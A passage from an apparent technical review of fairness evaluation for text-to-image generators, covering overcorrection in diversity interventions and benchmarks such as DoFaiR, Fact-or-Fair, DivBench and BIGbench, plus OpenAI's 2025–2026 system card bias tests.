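| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

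Across all 25 combinations, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed, going from 37.0 to 36.6 points. Eight combinations moved closer to an even split, eight moved further away, and nine stayed the same distance from it. Grok-2 went from drawing only male CEOs to drawing only female ones, so its demographic spread stayed at zero.

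Race often changed in the same way. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian. Imagen's CEOs went from all White to 89% Asian and 11% Black. Some results improved. DALL-E 3's CEOs went from 80% Asian, 10% Black and 10% White to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White, though all of them were now women. The percentages leave out people the annotators assigned to other groups, such as Latino or Middle Eastern.

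Ten pictures are too few to measure a moderate skew, but chance can't explain most of the reversals. A model that drew men and women equally often would show the same gender in all ten pictures in only about one of every 500 sets.

A likely explanation is that an image generator can't follow an instruction about a batch when it generates each picture separately. Raza and colleagues' sample code requests one picture at a time. The model has no information about the other nine, so it can respond to "diversity" only by making the person in that picture less typical. If it does that every time, it replaces one stereotype with another. A random draw for each picture, as in Fair Diffusion, avoids the problem.

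All five jobs are open prompts, so the reversals that Raza and colleagues call overcorrection aren't over-diversification, and the study doesn't show what the instruction does to a fixed prompt. A job-title score would detect most of these reversals. The best evidence on fixed prompts is from Wan and colleagues, who found that a similar instruction made DALL-E 3 less accurate about historical groups.

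### Whether the changes reach fixed prompts

Other methods are also tested mostly on job lists. *FairGen* (2024) generates 100 pictures for each of 100 jobs, using the same face template as Shen and colleagues. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (2023) uses 150 jobs and 20 words for emotions or character, such as "compassionate" and "stubborn". *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) includes a model from the recent FLUX.2 family, but the paper's list of 33 jobs and four templates follows earlier work. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with these will use job titles too, which helps explain why the practice persists.

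Some developers treat prompts that fix who is shown as a separate problem. EquiSteer does this with a gate, and the DivBench paper does it with context-aware steering. But for the reward, the fine-tuning and the two steering methods described here, the published scores don't show how often they get such prompts wrong. The evidence of spillover from these methods is about image quality, backgrounds and untargeted attributes.

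Training on open prompts may do little harm to fixed ones. Explicit words strongly affect these models' output, as Seshadri and colleagues found with captions that specified a gender. A model can also learn to vary people only when the prompt doesn't specify who to show, even without being taught the distinction, because that may require the smallest change to what it already does. Zhang and colleagues' filter and continued training on real captions both make this more likely.

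Optimising for spread may harm these prompts because all prompts share the same weights. Shen and colleagues mostly adjusted the text encoder, which turns both "an accountant" and "an actress" into numbers. Nothing in their training penalises a change in how it encodes "an actress". They also found that the effect extends to unfamiliar wording, though Park and colleagues' results suggest that it is weaker there.

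The risk probably varies among fixed prompts. "A male nurse" contains the word "male", which is very common in training captions and directly opposes the change. "A pope" or "a Viking" has no such word, so the model treats it much like any other job title, and only associations from the original training data indicate who should appear. Diversity training also tries to weaken those associations, since the model learned to link both popes and electricians with men from captioned pictures. Tuned models will therefore probably make more mistakes when history or a rule settles the attribute than when the prompt states it.

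Methods that pick an attribute at random for each picture carry a more direct risk, because they push the model towards that attribute even if it would have drawn the right person. Whether this causes an error depends on how strong the push is. A push strong enough to turn nearly every male mechanic into a woman on demand may well also turn a pope into a woman.

Testing whether the tuned model gets gender wrong more often than the original would take little extra computing. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning for gender took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics cards, and their main gender test needed 3,000 pictures, 60 for each of 50 jobs. Another 3,000 would be enough for this test, half for prompts that state a gender and half for prompts that imply one, and the same classifier could label them.

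## Test sets built on historical and statistical facts

To find out whether a model draws the wrong people on fixed prompts, a tester needs to know the correct answers. A prompt such as "a male nurse" contains the answer, but for a historical group somebody has to look it up. Wan and colleagues did this for 756 groups, such as the Founding Fathers, to build a test set called DoFaiR (DemOgraphic FActualIty Representation).

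### How DoFaiR gets its answers

Wan and colleagues first asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for ten famous events in a given period and continent in which most of the people belonged to a given race or gender. They also asked for three groups of participants in each event. The periods run from 1700 to 2024. The seven races are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Specifying the majority in each request kept the list from consisting mostly of White men.

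GPT-4o then wrote search queries about who took part, and the software retrieved matching passages from Wikipedia. From these passages GPT-4o recorded which race or gender was dominant in the group and which were present at all, and cited its evidence. Wan and colleagues dropped entries that lacked evidence. They also removed entries whose wording specified women, because they wanted models to infer gender from history. DoFaiR therefore tests attributes that a prompt implies, where diversity tuning seems most likely to cause mistakes.

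This process produced more than 7,700 candidates. To limit costs, Wan and colleagues kept 600 entries about race, 100 per continent, and 156 about gender. Two student volunteers checked 100 of the race entries and 30 of the gender entries and found about 93% of the labels correct. They mainly checked whether the Wikipedia passages supported GPT-4o's answer, so they would have noticed a misreading more easily than a gap in Wikipedia. If an article about an army doesn't mention a small minority in its ranks, the answer key will probably list that minority as absent.

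In the test, a model draws "the representative people" of one group at one event, with clear faces. FairFace, a classifier, then labels each face by gender and by one of the seven races. DoFaiR's main measures compare these labels with the key:

- Dominant-group accuracy is the share of the seven races that the picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant.
- Groups-present accuracy is the share of the seven races that the picture correctly includes or leaves out.
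- Divergence is the number of races in the picture minus the number in the key, as a percentage of seven. Zero is ideal, and a positive figure means that the pictures show too many races.

Suppose a group was entirely White, and the picture shows mostly White people with one Black and one East Asian person. Dominant-group accuracy is 100%, groups-present accuracy is 71% because the picture wrongly includes two of the seven races, and divergence is 29%.

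Both accuracies can be fairly high even when the results are poor. If one race dominated the real group and the picture shows a different one as dominant, only two of the seven races are wrong, so the picture still scores 71%. By the paper's counts, the real groups contained about 2.3 races on average, so a tester who marked all seven races as absent every time would get a groups-present accuracy of about 68%.

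### What two diversity prompts did to DALL-E 3

Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 with and without diversity instructions. One instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The other added the condition that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The table shows the race results for DALL-E 3, including three attempts to repair the damage these instructions caused. The last two columns give the number of races per picture, and all other figures are percentages.

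| Prompt | Dominant-group accuracy | Groups-present accuracy | Divergence | Races wrongly added | Races wrongly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4 | 64.9 | 19.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| "Diverse" | 72.3 | 56.6 | 28.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "Diverse" + step-by-step reasoning | 77.9 | 64.8 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "Diverse" + facts from a language model | 80.0 | 66.1 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| "Diverse" + facts from Wikipedia | 78.2 | 68.6 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
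| "Irrespective" | 72.2 | 56.4 | 31.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| "Irrespective" + step-by-step reasoning | 79.1 | 62.9 | 23.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| "Irrespective" + facts from a language model | 77.1 | 60.9 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| "Irrespective" + facts from Wikipedia | 81.1 | 69.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The last two columns follow from the paper's figures but don't appear in it. Groups-present accuracy gives the total number of races wrongly added to or missing from a picture, and divergence gives the difference between the number added and the number missing. Separating these counts matters because opposite errors cancel in divergence, as they do in DALL-Eval's signed average.

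The instructions lowered groups-present accuracy by about eight points. They added an average of 0.6 or 0.7 wrong races per picture, while the number of real races missing fell by at most 0.1. On these prompts, the instructions therefore increased over-diversification much more than they reduced under-diversification. More diversity wasn't always an error, since accuracy fell for just under two-thirds of the 54.7% of entries whose pictures became more racially diverse.

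Even without an instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures contained nearly two races that the key counts as absent. Some of these are probably labelling errors. FairFace got the race wrong for about a fifth of the faces in one later check, so a picture of ten White people could easily seem to include a second race. Gaps in Wikipedia may account for others. DALL-E 3 also rewrites prompts before generating images, so its results without an instruction may already include some deliberate diversification.

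The gender results aren't reliable enough to use. For the "diverse" instruction, the paper gives identical figures for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. The paper's breakdown of the data also counts men as present in 158 gender entries, although there are only 156. According to that breakdown, divergence couldn't exceed about 13% even if every picture showed both men and women, but the paper reports more than 20%.

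This affects the paper's best-known number, a 181.66% increase in divergence. It is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3, two for race and two for gender, and one of the four comes from the duplicated row. The gender increases are so large partly because they start from a divergence of only 5.2%. The race increases are about 50% and 63%.

### Did the model err or obey?

A user who types "the Founding Fathers from diverse racial groups" has asked for a historically inaccurate picture, so part of the fall in accuracy comes from models following the prompt. The results for the two models fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion 2, which is generally worse at following prompts, lost three to five points of groups-present accuracy, while DALL-E 3 lost eight.

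Wan and colleagues can reply that they were testing something that developers do. A company can add such an instruction to every prompt without showing it to the user, who then asks for the Founding Fathers and gets a historically inaccurate image. DoFaiR is a good test of that practice, and its results are a strong argument against adding the same instruction to every prompt. The wording of the "irrespective" instruction also weakens the obedience explanation. It sets a condition that was false of many historical groups, so a careful reader might conclude that it doesn't apply to them, yet DALL-E 3 lost just as much accuracy with it.

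The experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer tunes a model's weights for diversity, because the tuned model gets no instruction that conflicts with the facts. A researcher could test this by running DoFaiR's plain prompts before and after tuning and comparing the results.

### Giving the model the facts

Wan and colleagues call their remedy fact-augmented intervention. Before DALL-E 3 generates an image, a language model identifies who belonged to the historical group and turns the answer into an instruction, which the software adds to the diversity prompt. The language model relies on its training in one version and uses passages from Wikipedia in the other. They tested the method only on DALL-E 3, because Stable Diffusion 2 produced distorted images with prompts that long.

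The Wikipedia version worked better. It brought groups-present accuracy to 68.6% and 69.5%, above the 64.9% that DALL-E 3 achieved with no diversity instruction, and reduced divergence to about 14–15%. But the answer key also came from Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues built the search queries for the remedy and the key in the same way, and used GPT-4o to interpret the passages for both. If Wikipedia omits a group or GPT-4o misreads an article, the remedy and the key will tend to share the mistake, and a picture that repeats it will count as accurate. The version without Wikipedia is a fairer test, and its gains were smaller. Scoring both versions against an answer key compiled by historians would show how much of the difference is real.

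The paper dismisses the simpler remedy of telling a language model to "think step by step", because the model could correctly work out that only men took part in an event and then plan how to include women anyway. But on race, this remedy did about as well as asking the model for facts. It recovered nearly all the lost accuracy with the "diverse" instruction, and did slightly better than asking for facts with the "irrespective" instruction. Much of the harm from the diversity prompts may therefore come from adding them without any further reasoning, and a developer could reduce it without building a retrieval system.

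DoFaiR contains only prompts about historical groups, so it can't show whether the remedy preserves demographic spread on open prompts. *Who Defines Fairness?* applies a similar idea to jobs. For "a doctor", a language model looks up the racial shares and returns them with sources and a confidence score. In the paper's example, the shares are 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The software then writes prompts for each group and samples from them according to those shares. Because it assigns a group to each picture, it avoids the reversals that Raza and colleagues found when they asked for diversity "across the batch".

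If the language model finds no statistics or has low confidence in them, the system uses a preset target. The default is equal shares of the skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. This is reasonable for an obscure job, but it would cause over-diversification in images of obscure historical groups, where the facts are hardest to find. To handle both kinds of prompt, a system would need to tell them apart and use a different fallback for each.

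### Fact-or-Fair

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on DoFaiR, based their test, *FACT-OR-FAIR*, on present-day statistics. They collected 19 for the United States, including unemployment, poverty, crime, voter turnout, life expectancy and obesity. For each one they wrote "objective" queries, which should get a factual answer, and "subjective" queries, which shouldn't favour any group. They later retitled the paper *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* and described the two types as descriptive and normative, the same distinction Angelina Wang and colleagues draw.

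The test covers six language models and four image generators: Midjourney, DALL-E 3, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX 1.1 Pro. A language model must name the gender or race with the highest or lowest value of a statistic. An image generator is given the statistic's definition and asked for, say, "a portrait of a person representing the highest" crime rate. A matching subjective prompt asks for someone "most likely to engage in shoplifting in a supermarket". Each image generator draws 20 pictures per query, and FairFace labels them. The factuality score is the share of answers or faces that belong to the correct group. The fairness score combines normalised entropy with a measure comparing the people drawn for "highest" with those drawn for "lowest".

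### The bound on accuracy and entropy

Huang and colleagues prove that factual accuracy limits entropy. Suppose a query has $k$ possible groups, one of them correct, and the model picks the correct one in a share $a$ of its answers. Entropy is then highest if the remaining answers are spread evenly over the other $k-1$ groups, which gives

$$H_{\max} = -\frac{a \log a + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

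With two groups and an accuracy of 0.9, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and entropy can't exceed 0.47. With four groups, entropy is highest when the correct group has a share of 0.9 and each of the others has about 0.033, which gives 0.31. The limit is zero at an accuracy of 1, and reaches 1 only when the model is right as often as random guessing would be. The published proof covers a single query, but the limit also holds for averages over many queries because it is a concave function of accuracy.

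Huang and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off between factuality and fairness. The mathematics is correct, but it applies only when the accuracy and entropy scores come from the same queries. A model can't draw only men for a prompt and also draw men and women equally often for it, but it can draw only men for "a pope" and men and women equally often for "a doctor", as the hypothetical Model B does. It then gets full marks for accuracy on the first prompt and for entropy on the second. The bound therefore doesn't force developers to give up accuracy on fixed prompts to get more spread on open ones.

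The paper's results for language models illustrate this. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the objective queries about gender correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness on the subjective ones. Meta's Llama 3.2 did slightly better on both, with 96.7% and 98.7.

The paper also measures each model's distance from the limit and treats a small distance as good. But this measure doesn't distinguish knowledge from guessing. The distance is zero for a model that answers every objective query correctly, with an entropy of 0, and also for one that guesses at random on those queries, with accuracy at chance and an entropy of 1.

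### What one portrait cannot show

On the objective queries, the image generators did about as well as random guessing. They drew the correct gender between 48.9% and 58.4% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the correct race between 22.5% and 30.3% of the time, where chance is 25%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generators lack knowledge of the world, but the prompts are at least as likely an explanation.

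A crime rate describes a group, so no single face can represent it correctly. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the population and has a poverty rate of 20%, while another makes up 60% and has a rate of 10%. The larger group contains three times as many poor people, so an artist who knew all the statistics might draw someone from that group as a typical poor person. Fact-or-Fair would mark the picture wrong because the smaller group has the higher rate. For "the highest life expectancy", a model might sensibly draw a very old person of any race.

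A perfect score would also be undesirable. To get one, a model would have to draw the race with the highest crime rate in all 20 portraits for the crime prompt, but draw every race equally often when asked for a likely shoplifter. Few users would see enough difference between those two requests to expect opposite results. The language-model version doesn't have this problem, because a question about which group has the highest rate can be answered in words. GPT-4o still scored only 54.6% on race on that version, and Huang and colleagues note that organisations define racial categories differently.

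The fairness score has a separate flaw. If $E$ is the entropy and $K$ is the similarity between the people drawn for "highest" and those drawn for "lowest", with 1 meaning identical, then

$$\text{fairness} = E + K - E \times K$$

A model that draws a man for every prompt has an entropy of 0 and a similarity of 1, so its fairness is 1, the maximum. Huang and colleagues accept this because such a model doesn't associate either gender with crime or wealth. Measuring similarity is useful because it can detect when a model draws one race for likely criminals and another for unlikely ones, which entropy alone can't. But when the two measures are added in this way, a model with high similarity can score highly for fairness despite an extreme skew. Midjourney's fairness for gender on the subjective queries was 99.0 out of 100, although its average entropy of 0.74 corresponds to a split of roughly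 79 to 21.

The similarity measure is also unreliable with 20 pictures. The published formula gives zero if a group appears among the "highest" pictures but not among the "lowest". If a model drew a group 5% of the time for both prompts, this would happen by chance in about 23% of comparisons. At least one published score is also wrong. The paper gives FLUX a fairness of 30.4 for race on the subjective queries, but the paper's own formula gives about 70. The paper also lists 30.4 as FLUX's distance from the limit, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong table.

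These flaws matter for detecting unconditional diversity. If Model A randomised race among four groups as well as gender, it would score 50% for factuality on gender, 25% for factuality on race, and nearly 100% for fairness on both. It would average about 69%, slightly above the 67.5% of DALL-E 3, the best of the four image generators. Model B would score the same, because a request for a portrait of someone "representing" a statistic doesn't specify who should appear, so B would randomise too. Huang and colleagues cite Gemini's historical errors as a motivation for their work, but their test would rank a model that makes such errors first among the image generators.

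### Later test sets

More recent work uses prompts that limit who could plausibly appear without specifying each person. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, from the 17th century to the 21st, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 30,000. Unlike DoFaiR, the test has no named events, so it shows how models depict ordinary people in the past. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić report that the images don't match historically plausible shares of race and gender.

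However, the plausible shares are estimates from a language model, and the prompts don't mention a place. Most people in the 18th century lived in Asia, but someone who types an English prompt may have Europe in mind. The plausible shares depend on which region the estimates are based on, so a mismatch could be an error in the picture or in the estimate.

The study also shows that the visual style of generated historical scenes can make faces hard to label. SDXL drew 93% of its 17th-century pictures as engravings, and 73–82% of the three models' pictures of the 1910s were monochrome. Asking SDXL for photorealism reduced the share of engravings only to 83%. Skin tone is hard to judge in an engraving, so the racial labels are probably less reliable for these pictures than for modern portraits.

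To detect anachronisms, such as a laptop in the 1930s, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had a language model list objects that would be out of place and turn each one into a yes-or-no question. Three models that can read images then voted on each answer. The same method could check for people who are out of place, for example by asking whether any of the cardinals in a picture is a woman. That would avoid estimating demographic shares, though it would still rely on the language model for accurate history.

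Another approach is to compare generated pictures with real ones. *FAGER (2026)* judges whether pictures are factually correct and improves those that aren't. Its tests include 99 prompts about history, each with a real image and an incorrect one from DALL-E 3. A real image can show who was present without a list of racial categories. But the test counts a scoring method as correct if it rates the real image at least as highly as the generated one, so a method that gave every image the same score would pass every time. FAGER also scores pictures that were improved using its own feedback, so the improvement is hard to interpret for much the same reason as with DoFaiR's Wikipedia remedy.

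*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators (2026)* avoids Fact-or-Fair's problem with single portraits. It uses surnames, places and jobs as cues, with prompts such as "person with the last name Chen", and compares the racial mix of 100 pictures with US Census data. It measures total variation distance, the share of pictures in which the person's race would have to change to match the census. If 95% of the people with a surname belonged to one of four races, a model that drew all four equally often would have a distance of 0.70, so the test penalises unconditional diversity when a cue strongly predicts race. It also penalises a model that draws too few people from a minority when the cue is only weakly predictive.

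All the models did well on some strong cues, with distances below 0.1 for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". They did worst on surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, and it showed 20% too many White people for jobs. These errors are mostly under-diversification, which a test limited to historical groups with one dominant race could easily miss. The answer key is specific to the United States, since a surname that points to one race there may point to another elsewhere.

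## Test sets that score both kinds of error

A list of job titles can't distinguish Model B from Model A, which randomises gender on every prompt, and a test of only historical groups can't distinguish Model B from Model C, which draws one gender 90% of the time on open prompts. To rank Model B above both, a test set has to be two-sided, meaning it contains both open and fixed prompts and penalises both kinds of error.

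### How DivBench sorts its prompts

Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, a small test set, to score both kinds of error. Its 60 items include "professor", "nun" and "samurai". Twenty leave both gender and race open, 20 fix gender and 20 fix race. Each image generator produces 100 images of each item. Llava, a model that answers questions about pictures, then labels the people as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

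To decide whether an attribute is open or fixed, Friedrich and colleagues use four grounds:

- Nothing settles the attribute, so every group should appear. Examples are "farmer" and "housekeeper".
- The word itself contains the attribute, as "actress" does.
- An institutional or historical rule settles it. Only a baptised man can become pope.
- The group is well documented and nobody in it has the attribute. No woman has been president of the United States.

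They checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts. In their example, a Wikidata query retrieves everyone who was King of France, along with each person's gender. All the results are male, so the label is "male". Anyone can repeat the query, which makes the answer key easier to check than one written by a language model. This method works best for titles with a complete list of holders. A database of notable people is much less help for "medieval European peasant", another of the items.

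The open items go beyond jobs to include "rich person", "poor person", "pirate" and "human", so a developer who had corrected a model only for a standard list of occupations would probably still lose points.

### Precision and recall

DivBench scores models on precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Precision measures what share of the labels found in the pictures belong there, and it falls when a model over-diversifies. Recall measures what share of the expected labels appear in the pictures, and it falls when a model under-diversifies.

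$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels found}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels expected}}$$

F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value on either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A test set might have just two prompts, "pope" and "CEO", and score only gender. The expected labels are "male" for the pope and both "male" and "female" for the CEO, three in all. The test might count a label as found if any picture shows it, and add up the labels over both prompts.

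| Model | Popes | CEOs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random on every prompt | men and women | men and women | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| B: random on open prompts only | men | men and women | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draws only men | men | men | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Model B now comes out ahead of Model A. Recall also avoids the dispute over reference distributions, because it depends on which groups appear and not on their shares. A set of nurse images with 87% women and a set with 50% women both include men and women, so both get full recall.

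### What the published method leaves out

Friedrich and colleagues don't explain how they combine the labels on 100 pictures into one list for the prompt, and the scores depend heavily on the rule they use.

If one picture is enough to count a group as present, as in the table, Model C gets perfect scores too. A 10% minority is practically certain to turn up among 100 pictures, and even a 2% minority would do so 87% of the time. The same rule makes precision very sensitive to classifier errors. If Llava got the gender wrong for one face in 100, about 63% of all-male sets of popes would seem to include a woman, and precision on that prompt would fall to 0.5 for those sets. Most of the tested models had high precision, which suggests either a very accurate classifier or a stricter rule.

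A minimum share would solve the second problem, but Model C's recall would then depend on whether the minimum was 5% or 15%. Taking the most common label for each prompt wouldn't work, because recall on gender for a CEO could never exceed one half. The code would resolve this, but the address given in the paper is a placeholder.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the scores add up labels across prompts or average the score of each prompt. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, one model might randomise gender and race on every prompt, while another shows only one gender and one race per prompt, matching whatever the prompt fixes. If only the fixed attribute counts on fixed prompts, adding up labels over the 60 items gives the random model an F1 of 0.80 and the narrow one 0.67. Averaging precision and recall over prompts instead gives 0.74 and 0.88. The order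 reverses because an open prompt has six expected labels and a fixed one has only one, so adding up labels gives the open prompts far more weight.

### What DivBench found

The test covered nine image generators: DALL-E 3, Adobe's Firefly, Google's Imagen 3, two versions of FLUX.1 and four of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all had high precision, but recall varied widely. Firefly had noticeably lower precision but the highest recall and F1. DALL-E 3 came second on F1, mostly because of its precision.

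Friedrich and colleagues point out that the product with the most over-diversification errors came first overall. This happened because the ranking gives precision and recall equal weight. A publisher of history textbooks would probably rank the products differently, and can do so only because the paper also reports precision and recall separately.

They then tried their diversity interventions on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The context-blind version of Fair Diffusion lowered precision. Two methods used Llama 3 to decide what to vary, one by rewriting the prompt and the other by steering the picture. Rewriting the prompt had the best precision, recall and F1 in the comparison, which included Firefly and the unmodified model.

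The intervention surprisingly improved precision on fixed prompts, where even a good diversity intervention might be expected to change nothing. This is probably because the rewritten prompt includes details that the original only implied, such as that a pope is a man.

This is good evidence that a developer can reduce both errors at once, though it comes from one base model and 60 short items. Llama 3 completes a sentence that begins "The face of a [item]", which suits a noun such as "pope". A request for a family wedding in 1950s Seoul, with guests from abroad, is harder to classify, and DivBench includes no requests like it.

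### BIGbench

A year earlier, *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had divided a much larger set of prompts in a similar way. Its implicit prompts, such as "a nurse", leave sex, race and age open, while its explicit prompts, such as "an African nurse", name one of the three. Explicit prompts outnumber implicit ones by nearly nine to one, because the named attribute can be one of two sexes, four races or three age groups. The prompts cover 179 jobs, 11 sets of social relations and 12 pairs of opposite adjectives. There are 47,040 prompts in all, and a model has to draw eight pictures for each, which makes more than 376,000.

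The score for explicit prompts is the share of pictures that show the named attribute. For implicit prompts, the score compares the observed shares $p_i$ with reference shares $r_i$, which come from US labour statistics for sex and age within jobs and from world population figures for most other comparisons:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum p_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}} + 1\right)$$

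The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of shares match. (A caption in the paper describes lower scores as better, but higher scores are better according to the formula and the rest of the text.) Shares are never negative, so $S$ can't fall below 0.5. A model that draws only men still scores 0.85 for a job in which half the workers are women, so the eight ordinary generators' scores of 0.82 to 0.89 across all attributes are much less impressive than they sound.

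Models that did well on one kind of prompt didn't always do well on the other. PixArt-Σ had the lowest score on implicit prompts and the highest on explicit ones (95.7%). Stable Cascade was second on implicit prompts but last on explicit ones, while SDXL did well on both.

Luo and colleagues also tested three methods for reducing bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Fair Diffusion and the fine-tuning method from Shen and colleagues. All three raised the implicit score, from 0.87 to between 0.89 and 0.93. BIGbench reports no explicit scores for them, explaining that the methods target only implicit bias, but that is the best reason to run the explicit prompts. Luo and colleagues could have used those prompts to check whether optimising for spread worsens results for prompts that name an attribute, but the published results don't show whether it does.

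BIGbench's explicit prompts would catch only the most obvious damage. A model that obeyed words such as "African" and "male" but drew popes of both genders would still get a full score, because BIGbench has no prompts in which history or a rule determines an attribute. DivBench's 40 fixed items cover more ways of determining who should appear than BIGbench's tens of thousands.

A low score on fixed prompts can come from too little diversity in training as well as from too much later intervention to diversify the output. In BIGbench, all the ordinary generators failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife", but they could mostly draw a White husband with an East Asian wife. Luo and colleagues link this failure to a stereotype about whom East Asian men marry, and they also suspect that training data contain too few pictures of mixed groups. To tell whether training or intervention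 caused a low score, a tester needs the same model's score before and after the intervention.

Naming one attribute in a prompt can also skew another. SDXL Turbo drew women in 51% of its pictures of "tennis player" but only 22% for "South Asian tennis player". Neither prompt specifies gender, but the explicit score for the second prompt covers only race, so drawing mostly men doesn't lower it. A two-sided test could score the same pictures for accuracy on the named attribute and for spread on the others.

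### OpenAI's two tests in 2025

OpenAI ran both kinds of test on its own products. On 25 March 2025, it released 4o image generation, an image generator built into its GPT-4o model, along with a system card, which describes a model's risks and the tests its developer has run. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares the new generator with DALL-E 3.

For the open half, OpenAI used prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI reports each demographic group's share of the people pictured, the entropy, and how often outputs are heterogeneous. A prompt counts as heterogeneous if 20 pictures generated from it include more than one gender, or more than one race.

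For the fixed half, OpenAI checks for "ahistorical and unrealistic" people on prompts such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is the share of pictures with the expected attributes. OpenAI leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for different demographics, and expects the model to follow such requests even if the result is historically inaccurate. This avoids the ambiguity in DoFaiR, where a model could lose points for obeying an instruction.

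| Measure (open prompts show individuals) | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share perceived as male | 86% | 79% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Share perceived as White | 90% | 67% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Expected people on fixed prompts | 92% | 97% |

Every measure improved. Spread rose on open prompts while the error rate on fixed prompts fell from 8% to 3%, as one would expect from a move towards Model B. This agrees with Friedrich and colleagues' result for prompt rewriting, but is weaker evidence about diversity interventions because OpenAI changed the whole model. The new generator follows instructions better and can draw on information from GPT-4o, so it might have become more accurate about history without any change in how OpenAI handles diversity.

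The card also omits the number of prompts and pictures for the fixed half. With 100 pictures per model, a difference of five points could be due to chance. DALL-E 3 did much worse on the historical groups in DoFaiR, so OpenAI's prompts may be mostly easy, but the measures differ too much to be sure.

The gender results are worse than they look from the overall split of 79 to 21. That split has an entropy of 0.74, but the card gives 0.27, so OpenAI must have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged. Only 46% of prompts were heterogeneous, so the other 54% showed the same gender in all 20 pictures.

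Heterogeneity is an easy standard to meet, because one different picture in 20 is enough. If a model draws women 5% of the time for a job, about 64% of its sets will include at least one. At 10%, the figure is 88%. If the classifier got gender wrong for 2% of faces, a third of all-male sets would also count as heterogeneous. Pictures of groups pass more easily because they contain more people. For the new model, every group prompt counted as heterogeneous on race, even though 64% of the people were White and the entropy was only 0.50.

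Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI writes that its future work on gender will "focus on increasing the frequency of heterogeneous outputs and Shannon entropy", and calls both "key metrics" for measuring progress. This counts against the defence that spread scores are audits and not targets, since a major developer says it intends to raise them. Both metrics use only open prompts. OpenAI doesn't name the score on fixed prompts as a key metric, and says the new model has saturated that test, leaving little room to improve. A saturated test can still detect a fall, but only if the developer keeps running it while raising the other scores.

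OpenAI writes that it expects entropy to reach neither 0 nor 1, but it doesn't say at what level entropy should stop increasing. The metric also conflicts with OpenAI's eventual aim, which is for open prompts to produce people who fit the user's location. If this worked well in Lagos, nearly every pictured doctor would be Black, and race entropy would be close to zero.

### What developers report in 2026

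OpenAI's system cards for newer image models no longer include the two-sided comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, contains neither a spread test nor a test for ahistorical people. Its main results concern prompts designed to produce pictures that break OpenAI's rules, such as sexual or violent ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published on 8 September, divides similar results into nine policy areas, including hate, and also omits both halves of the 2025 bias evaluation.

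OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to check whether entropy rose as planned or, if it did, whether accuracy on fixed prompts fell.

New figures would be especially useful because Images 2.0 can work differently from its predecessors in its thinking mode, where it can search the web before drawing and produce several pictures from one prompt. Searching could provide information about who belonged to a historical group. Planning several pictures together could let it vary the people across a batch, which the models in Raza and colleagues' study couldn't do when they drew each picture separately. Both improvements are plausible, but the card includes no evidence on either.

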